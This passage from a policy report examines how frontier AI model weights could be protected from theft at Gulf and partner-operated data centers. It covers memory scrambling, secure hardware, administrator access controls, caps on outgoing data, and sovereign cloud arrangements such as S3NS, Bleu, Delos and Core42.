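*CloakLM* takes an approach with lower overhead. It splits up the large blocks in which weights normally sit in chip memory and scatters the pieces in random order, so a thief who copies the raw contents cannot easily reassemble the model. Only the authorized software has the map of where the pieces are. CloakLM also slows copying by filling the connection to the chip with dummy traffic.

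In the tests, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours. They could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time when the blocks were scattered. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The system caused no measurable delay once a model was running. It added 9.1 seconds to the time needed to load an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model, or a little over a second per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take nearly 20 minutes longer to load, though several chips loading at once might shorten this.

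The researchers describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Their eight-hour test was short compared with the time a state could spend, and they tested only fairly small models. CloakLM also relies on the host computer's operating system being trustworthy. It could hinder an intruder who taps the hardware at a US-operated site, but the local firm's administrators could read the map at a host-operated one.

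**Chips that guard their own weights**

Other proposals would build the protection into the hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways to tie a model to a chip. The model could depend on tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique, so that copied files would not work on any other chip, or the manufacturer could build the weights permanently into the circuits. Either would make copying harder, but a host that took the chips might still have a working model. With permanent circuits, the laboratory would also have to ship new chips for every new model.

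*Tessera* (2026) decrypts weights inside the processor just before use, so main memory holds only encrypted data. The paper projects that this method could supply weights at 22.1 GB per second, or 98.4 percent of the peak speed of the memory used. However, Tessera is for small devices, such as those in vehicles. A GB300's memory delivers about 8,000 GB per second, so the projection is weak evidence of how much the same method would slow processors in a data center.

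*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests memory that wipes itself when someone tampers with it, and sealed enclosures around a chip, a server or a whole rack. Opening the enclosure could trigger the deletion of weights and keys. A false alarm would interrupt service for some hours, but the laboratory would still have the original weights at home. Heat is the harder problem, because AI chips need powerful cooling and every pipe or vent is a possible way through the enclosure.

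Gekker and colleagues propose the most ambitious design, a secure weight module that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device. The device would accept queries and return answers but have no command for reading out the weights. Even a technician with full control of the surrounding server would have about as much access to the weights as an ordinary customer.

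| Protection | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 1–3% of output when well configured, 30–40% with standard settings | On sale |
| Scattered memory layout | No measurable delay in use; about a second of extra loading time per billion parameters | Research software |
| Decryption inside the processor | Projected loss of under 2% of memory speed | Research design for small devices |
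| Secure weight module | Target of less than 10% | Proposal |

The figure for the module is a goal, because nobody has built the module yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to take several years. The module would not prevent attempts to imitate the model using its answers. Gekker and colleagues also leave open who would create, hold and replace the module's keys. With today's trusted execution environments, the hardware maker does this by default, but they suggest that a secure weight module may need a different arrangement.

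## Administrator access: who can log in to the machines

Encryption protects model weights until a machine loads them. After that, their safety depends largely on who has administrator access to the machine. A US company can keep this access to itself even in a building it rents, but a large site has several kinds of administrator access, and other companies keep some of them.

### Five kinds of privileged access

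Control plane administrators have the widest reach, because they can reconfigure thousands of machines at once and decide what software those machines load. An administrator of the host operating system, the basic software on a single server, can normally read that server's memory, including any weights that the hardware does not shield.

Firmware, the low-level software built into the server and its chips, runs below the operating system. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port that works even when the server is off. Engineers use it to restart a crashed machine or replace its firmware. An intruder could use it to alter the machine before the operating system and its defenses start. Remote attestation should detect altered firmware and withhold the key, but only the next time the machine requests one.

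Network equipment and building systems also have their own administrators. The table shows who would normally hold each kind of access. It is inferred from the operators' roles, because no Gulf operator appears to have published a full list of access rights.

| Access | What it allows | US-operated hall | Host-operated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Start, stop and reconfigure machines; choose their software | US operator | Local firm |
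| Host operating system | Read memory, change software, alter logs | US operator, unless its design rules out logins | Local firm |
| Firmware and management port | Restart machines and replace low-level software | US operator; hardware makers sign the firmware | Local firm; hardware makers sign the firmware |
| Network equipment | Redirect or record traffic; lift limits on outgoing data | US operator inside the hall; landlord or telecom company outside | Local firm inside; telecom company outside |
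| Building systems | Control power, cooling and doors | Landlord | Landlord, often the local firm itself |

As the third row shows, hardware makers have power at both kinds of site. A chip that accepts only firmware signed by its maker protects the weights from a local administrator who wants to alter the firmware, but it also requires everyone at the site to trust the maker.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a break-in to the control plane or the management controllers can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating the network that connects them as the most sensitive on the site and isolating it from the others. The study covers only training sites with a single owner and a single user. A Gulf campus may have a landlord, a chip owner, a cloud operator and a laboratory, and any of them might have reason to ask for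 a connection to that network.

### Remote administration, approval and logs

Microsoft separates the people who can touch its machines from those who can log in to them. According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, data center staff have no login to its online services. Engineers run the services remotely once a manager has approved their access. They use locked-down workstations with restricted USB ports and little software. If Microsoft follows the same practice inside G42's buildings, a technician in Abu Dhabi can replace a failed server but cannot log in to read its memory.

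Microsoft's *Enforcing Zero Standing Access* describes a further restraint, in which no account has administrator rights by default. Engineers receive them only when a task requires it and for a limited time, so a stolen password usually won't give an intruder those rights. But two hours of access is long enough to send a large model over a fast line, so time limits work best together with a limit on outgoing data.

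An operator can also require a second person to approve sensitive actions. Thiergart and colleagues propose that at least one of the two people come from the highest of five staff grades when the action involves the weights. The US government guidance they build on suggests rotating the duty so the same two people do not always work together. It also warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous when a fault threatens people's safety.

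The approver does not need a login, so one party can hold administrator access while another approves its use. Microsoft already does something similar in Europe. Under its Data Guardian service, staff who live in Europe must approve and monitor all remote access by Microsoft engineers to systems that hold European customers' data, according to Microsoft's *One year on* (2026).

**Example: an approver in Abu Dhabi**

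Suppose the UAE asked for a similar arrangement, and Microsoft agreed that a resident of Abu Dhabi must approve every login by its engineers in Seattle. The approver would see who was logging in and could refuse a repair, and might refuse all repairs under pressure from the government. But the host would not gain custody of the weights, because the approver could not log in to copy them.

Data Guardian also records each access in a "tamper-evident ledger". A ledger of this kind usually works as follows:

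1. The system writes an entry for each login or command.
2. It adds a digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the fingerprint of the one before.
3. Anyone who later changes an old entry also changes its fingerprint, which no longer matches the entries after it.

An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the operator should continuously copy the log to another country. A local administrator could then stop the logging but not erase the entries already copied, and the sudden gap would be a warning. Logs offer limited protection for weights because they usually reveal a theft only after it is too late to retrieve the copy, and they do not record someone reading a chip's memory with a probe.

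Chavez expected US export licenses for the Gulf to require logging, auditability and US inspection rights. The licenses may contain such terms, but none have been published. The July 2026 rule for the UAE sets no security standard, so approved companies there largely decide for themselves what to log and where to keep the logs.

### Amazon's servers without a login

Amazon Web Services says that nobody, including its most privileged staff, can log in to its cloud servers or read the memory a customer is using. The servers use a system called Nitro, which moves storage, networking and management onto separate cards with their own firmware. Maintenance staff can use only a fixed set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Because of these limits, engineers sometimes cannot investigate a rare fault on the machine where it occurs and have to reproduce it with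 the customer on separate test hardware.

Having no administrator login matters in a country where the authorities might pressure local employees, because nobody can order an employee to use a login that doesn't exist. In a post on a related service, AWS says its automated systems protect customers' content from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure".

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* ("Assessment of the security claims about the AWS Nitro System APIs"), found that the design fully supported all seven of Amazon's claims. Three of the features they describe bear directly on administrator access:

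- Each administrator receives a digital pass that expires after a short time and works only on specified resources. Quotas limit how many systems a dishonest administrator could affect.
- The system logs every request, including failed ones, and checks the log continuously for suspicious patterns.
- Servers run only tested and signed software, which employees cannot install directly.

AWS announced that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims". The review did support the claims about the design, but it was narrower than the announcement may suggest. Redford and Kuan interviewed Amazon's engineers and read its internal documents, but did no hands-on testing and did not check in detail whether the working system matched the design. They also excluded the control plane in general, the firmware, the Nitro cards, physical security and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among customers).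 The review therefore covers the administrative commands for the servers well but omits much of the other access in the table above.

Physical security is the most important omission for a site abroad. The Nitro cards are separate from the server's main board, but AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* says both usually share one enclosure and power supply. A person who opens the server can therefore reach both.

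Amazon has since produced stronger evidence for a small part of the system. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, an Amazon vice president, describes a new component that separates customers' virtual machines (software computers that share one server) from each other and from Amazon's staff. Engineers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification, whereas tests can check only particular cases. The proofs cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and assume that the hardware and the compiler (which translates the code for the machine) work correctly. Saidi says that outsiders will be able to inspect the code and proofs but gives no date. The component runs only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5, a general-purpose processor, so the proofs do not yet cover servers built around Nvidia's or Amazon's AI chips.

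Nitro also restricts Amazon's employees much more than it restricts Amazon itself. The company writes and signs the software, so it could in principle change the design, by choice or under a government's order. In practice, the power to sign an update is the highest level of administrator access. At a US-operated site, that power probably belongs to a team in the United States, which neither the landlord nor the local police can reach.

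Nitro also does not protect a customer from the customer's own administrators. If a laboratory rents virtual machines from Amazon, the laboratory's engineers can normally log in to them and may be able to copy the weights. Amazon and Humain have said they will jointly manage the chips in the AI Zone in Riyadh. Joint management could mean that Humain's staff run their own virtual machines without any access to the servers underneath, which would keep other companies' models out of their reach. The companies have not said whether this is the plan.

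### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

Amazon's design is meant for a public cloud with many customers, while the March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is for a laboratory's own isolated network. Under the draft, every machine that needs direct access to the weights would sit in a "weight enclave", a separate part of that network.

Each enclave must fit within a single facility. A laboratory could have one in Texas and another in Abu Dhabi, but could not link them with a direct network connection. This would make it hard to train one model across several sites. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, that couriers could carry each day's training updates between sites.

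Only software on an approved list could run inside an enclave. Engineers often write and try out code on a machine while investigating a problem, but for an enclave they would have to write it elsewhere, test it and have it signed first. An administrator who wanted to steal the weights would therefore need to get a malicious program past the reviewers, which is much harder than typing a copy command.

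Signed software can still leak data if an attacker combines individually harmless operations in a harmful order. Thiergart and colleagues say current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so the chip is only partly protected if that processor is compromised. One remedy is to allow only combinations of operations that reviewers have already checked as a unit. This makes the software more complicated but doesn't require a new chip.

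The benefit of a list of approved software depends on who controls the list. At a US-operated site, this could be the laboratory. At a host-operated site, it might be the local firm, and the list would then protect against intruders but not against the firm itself.

The laboratory's engineers could still, in principle, administer the machines from the United States. The draft allows an office in San Francisco, for example, to join the isolated network through encrypted links if the office meets the same physical standards as the data center. An ordinary office or an engineer's home would not qualify.

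No data center outside the United States appears to claim publicly that it meets the draft standard. This is unsurprising, since the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and its authors expect to revise it considerably. Their goal is that by 2028 or 2029, laboratories will be able to switch to this level of protection within six months of deciding to. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to adopting it.

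Even a future claim of compliance would need careful reading, because under the draft the organization's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that the facility meets the construction rules. A Gulf operator could therefore declare its own site compliant unless a laboratory or government insisted on an outside inspection.

### How long 1 TB takes to leave

The enclave's last defense is a physical limit on outgoing data. It should work even if every other protection fails and nobody notices the attempt. The time needed is the size of the weights in bits divided by the speed of the line. For 1 TB on a line of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s):

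8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

| Speed of the outside line | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

These times assume that the thief has the whole line. Sharing it with legitimate traffic would lengthen them, and compressing the weights to half their size would halve them. Even on the slowest line, a thief who went unnoticed for 93 days would have the complete model, probably while it was still valuable, so the operator also has to monitor the traffic and respond.

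The limit must apply to the enclave as a whole. If an operator gave each of 1,400 racks its own allowance of 1 Mbit/s, the site could send 1.4 Gbit/s, and a thief who controlled all the racks could take a different piece of the model from each:

8,000 gigabits ÷ 1.4 gigabits per second = about 5,700 seconds, or 1.6 hours

The cap's main assumption, as Thiergart and colleagues state, is that the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately needs to leave. This usually holds at a training site, because researchers need measurements and short results, and a courier can carry the finished model. If the traffic is still too large, the operator can summarize results inside the enclave or remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer.

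A public service has to send an answer to every user, and the operator has to set the limit high enough for the busiest hour.

**Example: ten million users**

Suppose a Gulf site serves ten million people, each of whom receives ten text answers a day, and an average answer takes up 2,000 bytes:

10,000,000 × 10 × 2,000 bytes = 200 GB a day, or about 18.5 Mbit/s on average

If peak traffic is three times the average, the limit has to be about 56 Mbit/s, of which 37 Mbit/s is unused on average. A thief could use that spare capacity to take 1 TB in about two and a half days without slowing the service. Pictures, sound and video would require a much higher limit, which would make the theft faster.

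The number of users matters more here than the fact that the site runs a finished model. A company whose 50,000 employees each receive 20 such answers a day would need only about 0.2 Mbit/s on average, so a cap of 1 Mbit/s would leave room for busy hours. A closed service for one large customer, such as the one the oil company ADNOC plans with OpenAI and G42, might therefore work under a tight limit if it mainly produced text. But ADNOC's oilfield analysis may generate much larger files, and the companies have published nothing about a limit.

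A cap also does little to protect a laboratory's know-how, which, as RAND points out, can leak from a visible screen.

### Does US operation settle the matter?

The usual argument for US-operated sites is that the host cannot copy the model weights without being able to log in to the machines. This argument is strong for routine access, because a host without a login has no ordinary way to obtain readable weights. At a host-operated site, the local firm's administrators might be able to copy the weights in minutes during a normal shift.

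US operation does not remove the risk of dishonest or careless insiders. A US operator's engineers can be bribed or threatened wherever they live, and vetting them is a separate problem. Restricting the commands engineers can run, as Amazon does, limits what any one of them can do. The laboratory's own staff may be the greater risk, since some need direct access to the weights for their work.

Vendors also keep some access. The firms that make AI servers, chips and network equipment supply updates and may send technicians for repairs. There are few such firms, which the Foundation for American Innovation says weakens buyers' position in negotiating security terms. Thiergart and colleagues would require an escort for every visiting technician and a log of everything the technician does. They would also test a sample of chips on arrival to check that their security features work. These rules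 are easier to enforce when the operator chooses the vendors and escorts, as a US company normally could in its own hall.

Remote administration gives intruders another way in. Someone who takes over an approved workstation in Seattle could reach machines in Abu Dhabi without entering the UAE. The intruder may then be hard to detect. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of traffic between AI chips, and that operators may hesitate to shut down a cluster because they would lose computing time.

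These risks also exist in Virginia, so they alone are not a reason to keep models out of the Gulf. The additional risk abroad comes mainly from exceptions to remote control. For example, if the connection to the United States fails, US engineers cannot fix anything, and the operator may be tempted to give someone at the site an emergency login. That would remove much of the protection, because the host country's police could order that person to use the login. Redford and Kuan report that Nitro was designed to have no emergency procedure for bypassing its safeguards. There is no public information on whether Microsoft, Oracle or OpenAI allow such a procedure at their Gulf sites.

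To judge these arrangements, outsiders would need to see the list of accounts and the approval records and try to break in, because an operator's assurance would not be enough. There is no agreed way to do this for AI sites. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for such attack tests as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, although Irregular, which helped design the study, sells such tests.

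## Clouds run by a local partner on US technology

A partner-operated cloud falls between a US-operated data center and a host-operated one. A US company licenses its cloud software to a separate local company, which employs the staff, runs the site and often holds the encryption keys. France, Germany and China have such clouds, and Gulf companies sell related products.

In Europe, the main purpose is to keep customers' data out of reach of US authorities, who can order US companies to hand over data stored abroad. Protecting a US laboratory's model from the local operator is a separate problem. The word "sovereign" in marketing tends to merge three kinds of custody:

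- Customer data: the documents, messages and questions that users put into the cloud.
- Cloud software: the control plane and related programs, which the US company writes and the partner runs.
- Model weights: these may belong to another company altogether, and may not be in the partner's cloud at all.

SKEMA Publika (2026), a French think tank, points out that an organization can keep its data in Europe and still depend on software whose updates and internal workings it doesn't control. Wavestone's *IA de confiance avec S3NS* (2026) ("Trusted AI with S3NS"), a guide the consultancy wrote with two cloud companies, likewise lists data, models, infrastructure and operations as separate things a customer may need to control.

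### How updates arrive and who inspects them

The best-documented case is S3NS, a French joint venture between the defense and technology group Thales, which holds the majority, and Google. Google supplies the software for PREMI3NS, the venture's main cloud, and S3NS runs the machines and the data centers. S3NS can also read Google's source code, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, which describes how an update reaches customers:

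1. Google releases the update, and S3NS diverts it to a quarantine environment that contains no customer data.
2. Automated tools open each program file and check it against a series of security criteria.
3. S3NS compares the behavior of the new version with that of the old one.
4. S3NS decides whether to install the update in the environment that customers use.

About five million system components go through updates each year:

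5,000,000 ÷ 365 = about 13,700 a day

S3NS has nearly 200 employees, so machines must do almost all of this work. Automated checks can catch a known weakness or an unexpected connection to the outside, but they are less likely to catch a subtle flaw that someone at Google, or an intruder there, has planted.

Inspection also takes time. Patience (2026) reports in *S3NS & Sovereignty* that new Google services used to reach S3NS's customers about six months after Google delivered them, and that S3NS now expects this to take about one month. Patience works for Futurum, a research firm whose clients include many technology companies.

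A similar delay to security updates would matter to a laboratory with weights in such a cloud. If the laboratory released its keys only to approved software, it would have to keep approving the old version until S3NS installed the new one, even if the old version had a flaw that exposed the weights.

### What support staff abroad can see

Google's staff have no access to PREMI3NS, according to Patience. S3NS handles the billing, and Google Cloud says customers' usage doesn't appear in Google's console. When something fails, S3NS must therefore fix it alone or choose what to show Google.

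In Germany, a government agency takes part in that choice. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, runs Microsoft's Azure technology for the public sector. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) monitors and controls the cloud's outgoing telemetry, the technical data that software sends to its maker, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch critical infrastructure lags Europe’s cloud sovereignty divide, SAP executive warns*. The Chinese version of Azure allows more contact, because its local operator can give Microsoft's engineers temporary, supervised access when it cannot solve a problem itself.

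This isolation benefits customers, but its effect on custody of model weights is mixed. It leaves fewer engineers in the United States who could steal a model or notice a local administrator copying one. The laboratory would depend on the partner for logs unless its contract provided for a separate copy.

### What still works if the US company withdraws

A partner-operated cloud would keep running for a time after its US supplier left. Vincent Strubel, the head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has estimated that S3NS and Bleu, a similar cloud based on Microsoft's technology, could keep their services working for six to twelve months without updates. LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance ou « d’obéissance » ?* ("A cloud of trust or 'of obedience'?") gives the estimate without a detailed breakdown. After that period, the main problem would probably be security flaws that nobody could fix.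 The partner would also need replacement hardware, which it may have to buy from other US companies.

Strubel argues that every cloud has such dependencies, even those built on open-source software, because no company or country can maintain all the necessary code and components alone. Sylvain Rutten, a French consultant, replies that French ownership and French data centers achieve little if critical software, updates and support remain under US influence. A deputy made a similar complaint about Bleu and S3NS in a written question to the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house.

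Suppliers can reduce the risk in advance. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. The partners would still need engineers who can maintain the code.

A laboratory can withdraw a model much faster than a software company can disable a cloud. If customers reach the model through a US-run service, the laboratory can cut them off immediately. If the weights are in the partner's cloud, the effect of withdrawing the model depends on who controls the encryption keys.

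**Example: six months without the laboratory**

Suppose the laboratory keeps the master key in the United States and refuses to release it again. As in the earlier example of a site without a connection, 1 percent of the working racks restart each day and cannot reload the model. After 180 days:

0.99¹⁸⁰ = about 0.16

Only about 16 percent of the racks would still run the model, although the cloud might be working normally. If the partner held the master key, all the racks could keep running the model, and the laboratory would have to rely on the courts.

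Keeping the key in the United States may conflict with the protection from foreign control that the customer is paying for. Strubel says France's qualification for trusted clouds is meant to prevent a foreign "kill switch". A key that a US laboratory could withhold would be a kill switch for the model, though not for the rest of the cloud. ANSSI does not appear to have ruled publicly on this arrangement.

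### France: S3NS and Bleu

The French qualification, SecNumCloud, has 276 requirements, including European ownership and protection from non-European law. S3NS obtained it for PREMI3NS in December 2025. On August 22, 2026, France made a qualified cloud compulsory for sensitive state data, according to Clubic's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*.

Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own equally, runs Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365. It was still seeking the SecNumCloud qualification in the autumn of 2026. By November 2025, ANSSI had accepted Bleu's evaluation plan, a step that LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* places two stages before the final decision. FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu*, an article produced with one of Bleu's partners, predicted a decision by the end of 2026 and said that the first customers had begun to move their data.

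Orange Business, part of one of Bleu's parent groups, is moving 70 percent of its internal IT to Bleu, but Converge Digest reports that Orange Business will keep critical data on its own cloud, Cloud Avenue. This may be partly because Bleu's qualification is unfinished.

Neither French cloud is known to hold the weights of a closed frontier model. In March 2026 PREMI3NS offered Nvidia H100 chips on which customers could run models they brought themselves. Google's AI platform was due there in the second half of the year, at first with published models only. S3NS told Patience that Gemini, Google's closed model, would follow, but gave no date.

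The delay is probably not due to a lack of memory. S3NS rents out H100s in groups of eight, and each has 80 GB:

8 × 80 GB = 640 GB

The 1 TB example model from earlier would not fit on one group but could fit on two. The commercial and security terms for Gemini may be harder to settle, though neither company has given a reason.

The AI plans announced for Bleu also include models that can run locally. Snowflake's *Un cloud souverain pour la France* ("A sovereign cloud for France"), from October 2026, says the US data company intends to offer its platform on Bleu through a European operator, and advertises a wide choice of self-hosted models. A second local firm would then run Snowflake's software on top of Microsoft's.

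### Germany: Delos and the OpenAI plan

Delos Cloud opened for production use in early 2026. Security-vetted German staff run it in German data centers, according to *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance*, a partner's press release published by Mittelstand Cafe.

In September 2025 SAP (2025) and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", which would offer OpenAI's models to the public sector on Delos in 2026. Neither company appears to have announced a launch by early December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and SAP to Launch 'OpenAI for Germany' in 2026* reports that SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips, enough to fill about 56 racks of 72 chips each. The chips are evidence that some models will run in Germany, but they do not prove that OpenAI's weights will be there, because Delos could use the chips to run published models instead.

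The announcements are compatible with several designs. Delos could forward each question to Azure machines that Microsoft runs, but sending government questions to a US company would defeat much of the plan's purpose. Microsoft or OpenAI could run a closed-off area inside Delos, but this would give a US company a role in operating a cloud that Germany wants under local control. Delos's own promises therefore best fit a design in which its staff run the machines that hold OpenAI's weights. OpenAI would then be trusting an SAP subsidiary with its model, unless the hardware prevented administrators from accessing the weights.

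A company wholly owned by Thales will run a second cloud on Google's technology, in Germany. It was available for early trials in 2026 and is due to open fully by the end of the year. According to the English announcement, carried by Aviation & Defence Universe, it has the same operating model as PREMI3NS, and customers will be able to use the French and German sites as backups for each other. This would protect customers against a failure at one site, but a second government could reach a copy of a laboratory's weights if they were part of the backup.

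### China: Azure, AWS and iCloud

Local partners have run US companies' clouds for longer in China, where the law restricts foreign companies from running cloud services themselves. A subsidiary of 21Vianet operates Azure there. The Chinese companies Sinnet and NWCD operate the AWS regions in Beijing and Ningxia, respectively. Sinnet bought the physical equipment for the Beijing region in 2017, while AWS kept its rights to the software. Customers need accounts separate from the ones they use elsewhere.

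A Chinese operator therefore holds the customers' data, while the US companies still supply the software. The weights of closed US models appear to have stayed outside China. When OpenAI blocked access to its service from China in July 2024, Microsoft said eligible Chinese customers could continue to use OpenAI's models through Azure regions in other countries. 21Vianet did not hold the weights of the models those customers used.

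This experience shows that a US company can license a cloud for years without handing over a frontier model. It is weaker evidence about what laboratories would choose in the Gulf, because US restrictions and China's rules for AI services also discourage them from placing models in China.

**Moving the keys to Guizhou**

Apple's iCloud involves only customer data, but it shows why the location of encryption keys matters. Before 2018, Apple kept the keys for Chinese users' accounts in the United States, so Chinese authorities who wanted readable data had to go through the US legal system. In February 2018, Apple transferred the Chinese service to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a state-owned company, and moved the keys to China. Apple said it alone would control the keys.

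Apple's control may well stop an ordinary employee of the Chinese partner from reading users' photographs. But Chinese authorities can now use Chinese law against people and equipment in China. A laboratory that moved its master key to Abu Dhabi would change its legal position in the same way, even if the same US company still controlled the key.

### The Gulf: Core42 and Oracle Alloy

Core42, G42's cloud company, sells a "sovereign public cloud" based on Microsoft Azure. Core42's control layer, Insight, governs where customers' data may be stored and who may use it. In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi government, Microsoft and Core42 agreed to build a cloud of this kind to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day.

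Core42's product is not necessarily a partner-operated cloud in the French sense. If it uses the Azure machines that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings, Core42 may control access to customers' data while Microsoft keeps custody of the cloud software and any closed weights there. That would be safer for OpenAI than customers might guess from the word "sovereign". This division of control could be quite different on machines that Core42 runs itself.

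Oracle Alloy is closer to the French model. It lets a local company sell Oracle's cloud services under its own name, from its own data centers and at its own prices. In 2025 du, an Emirati telecom company with state shareholders, agreed to use it for a cloud aimed at UAE government bodies. The public descriptions emphasize local control but do not show whether du or Oracle has administrator access to each layer.

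A customer also can't tell where a particular model is just from knowing that a cloud uses Alloy, because Oracle's AI service includes models that other companies run. According to Oracle's 2025 documentation, requests for Gemini went to machines hosted by Google, while xAI's Grok ran in an Oracle data center in an area that xAI managed. If du offered both models on these terms, its customers might see them in the same menu, but du would not hold the weights of either model.

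### Gemini on a customer's premises

Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud on machines in the customer's own building. The hardware ranges from a small portable appliance to full racks, and some versions never need to connect to Google or the internet. In August 2025, Google made Gemini generally available on the disconnected racks and named Singaporean government agencies among its users.

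Closed weights can also be stored in another company's data center. Cirrascale, a US cloud company, began offering Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud in April 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). The article, based on a press release, refers to Google's "most advanced AI models", but that phrase does not establish how soon each new version arrives.

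A disconnected site changes several of the protections described earlier:

- Someone has to bring updates in through a controlled transfer, so the customer can postpone them or refuse them.
- Google cannot watch the logs as events happen.
- A key server in the United States cannot check the machine at each restart, so the means of unlocking the weights must be on the premises.
- Google cannot switch the model off from abroad. It can build an expiry date into the software, but that works only while the software is intact.

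Google has said that on-premises Gemini uses Nvidia's confidential computing, which should keep the weights from the customer's ordinary administrators. However, the customer physically holds the machines and can work on them for months without anyone at Google noticing. Published attacks on other protected processors required this kind of access. The machines have no outside connection, which makes it harder for foreign hackers to steal the weights remotely but does little to stop the customer.

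Google has nevertheless accepted this risk for some customers, which weakens any claim that a laboratory could never let its closed weights leave machines run by US staff. Google may be relying on the hardware, its trust in particular customers, or both. It accepted Singapore as a customer, but it might not offer every Gulf government the same terms.

### Where the three kinds of custody end up

The table shows who holds the model weights, as far as public information allows. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from the companies' roles, and "calls" means customers send questions to a model run elsewhere.

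| Cloud | Customer data | Cloud software | Closed frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS (Google technology) | S3NS | Google writes it; S3NS inspects and runs it | None known; Gemini promised without a date |
| Bleu (Microsoft technology) | Bleu | Microsoft writes it; Bleu runs it | None known |
| Delos (Microsoft technology) | Delos | Microsoft writes it; Delos runs it | OpenAI models planned; location of weights undisclosed |
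| Azure and AWS in China | Chinese operators | US companies write it; Chinese operators run it | None known; OpenAI models by calls to Azure abroad |
| iCloud in China | Chinese partner stores it; Apple says it controls the keys | Apple | Not applicable |
| Core42's sovereign cloud on Azure | Core42 controls access (inferred) | Microsoft, with Core42's controls on top (inferred) | Undisclosed |
| Oracle Alloy | Local partner (inferred) | Oracle writes it; division of access undisclosed | Gemini by calls to Google; Grok in an area run by xAI |
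| Google Distributed Cloud, disconnected | Customer or its chosen operator | Google writes it; operator varies | Gemini on the premises |

Customers can call a closed model from a partner-operated cloud fairly easily if they let their prompts leave that cloud. The only clear case of closed frontier weights running on machines that aren't US-run is Gemini on Google's hardware and software package. The OpenAI plan in Germany could become another.

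### Is partner operation a workable compromise?

Its supporters can point to benefits for both sides. The customer gets US technology run by local staff under local law, and the US company keeps ownership of its software while earning money in a market that might otherwise be closed to it. ANSSI's reasoning supports the case for the customer, since a US supplier that has no access to the data cannot hand it over, even if an American court orders it to.

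The US side also keeps some influence. A partner that broke the agreement could lose updates, support and future chips, and might struggle to run the cloud after a year. Many public services could use a published model inside the partner's cloud and call a closed model for less sensitive work. Under that version of the compromise, the partner never receives closed weights.

This arrangement works much less well when a customer wants to use a closed frontier model and keep its questions inside the cloud. The question and the weights have to be on the same machine. If a US company runs that machine, its staff may be able to read the question, and if the partner runs it, the partner's staff may be able to read the weights.

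Strubel argues that encrypting data does not protect it from US law when a US company runs the cloud, because a provider that processes the data must sooner or later have access to the key. By the same reasoning, a local partner that runs a model will sooner or later have access to the key to the model's weights. A laboratory that worries about G42 or the UAE government would then be handing its model to the party it worries about.

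**The technical reply**

Confidential computing is a partial solution, since it can in principle hide the user's question and the model weights from whoever runs the machine. The laboratory and the partner could both inspect the software and agree on which version receives the key. S3NS's access to Google's source code suggests that suppliers will accept such inspection.

The same access could help a dishonest partner look for weaknesses. The partner also chooses who enters the building, so it could try physical attacks that the hardware does not stop. The technical protections are therefore fairly strong against an administrator acting alone but much weaker against the partner's management or the host state.

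**The contractual reply**

A contract can give the laboratory inspection rights, compensation and the power to withdraw its model. Part ownership may also help. Google is thought to hold about 20 percent of S3NS, which would give it some information about the company's finances and plans, but not access to its systems.

The value of these terms depends on the partner. Thales and SAP have large international businesses that a proven theft could damage badly, and a US company can sue them in independent courts. The same threat may deter G42, which also wants US chips and customers, but a contract with G42 does not bind the UAE government.

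European partners are also subject to orders from their own governments. SecNumCloud protects against non-European law, so it does not protect a US laboratory from a French order to S3NS. The laboratory may trust France more than the UAE, but because of its judgment of the two states rather than any feature of the technology.

A laboratory could also license only older models to partners, which would limit the damage from a theft. But an older model would be worth less to customers, who might do almost as well with a model whose weights are public and avoid the dispute over weights. Governments that want the newest models would still have to send their queries to a US-run machine or persuade the laboratory to trust the local operator.

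## Staffing: nationality, vetting and hiring quotas

Several employers usually supply the staff at a large data center, and most staff don't need a login. A landlord or local partner may choose the guards and technicians even if US engineers run the software from abroad. The guards' and technicians' employers, nationalities and vetting therefore affect who can reach the weights.

### Who works at a site

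The table is inferred from the roles, because no Gulf operator appears to have published a staff list.

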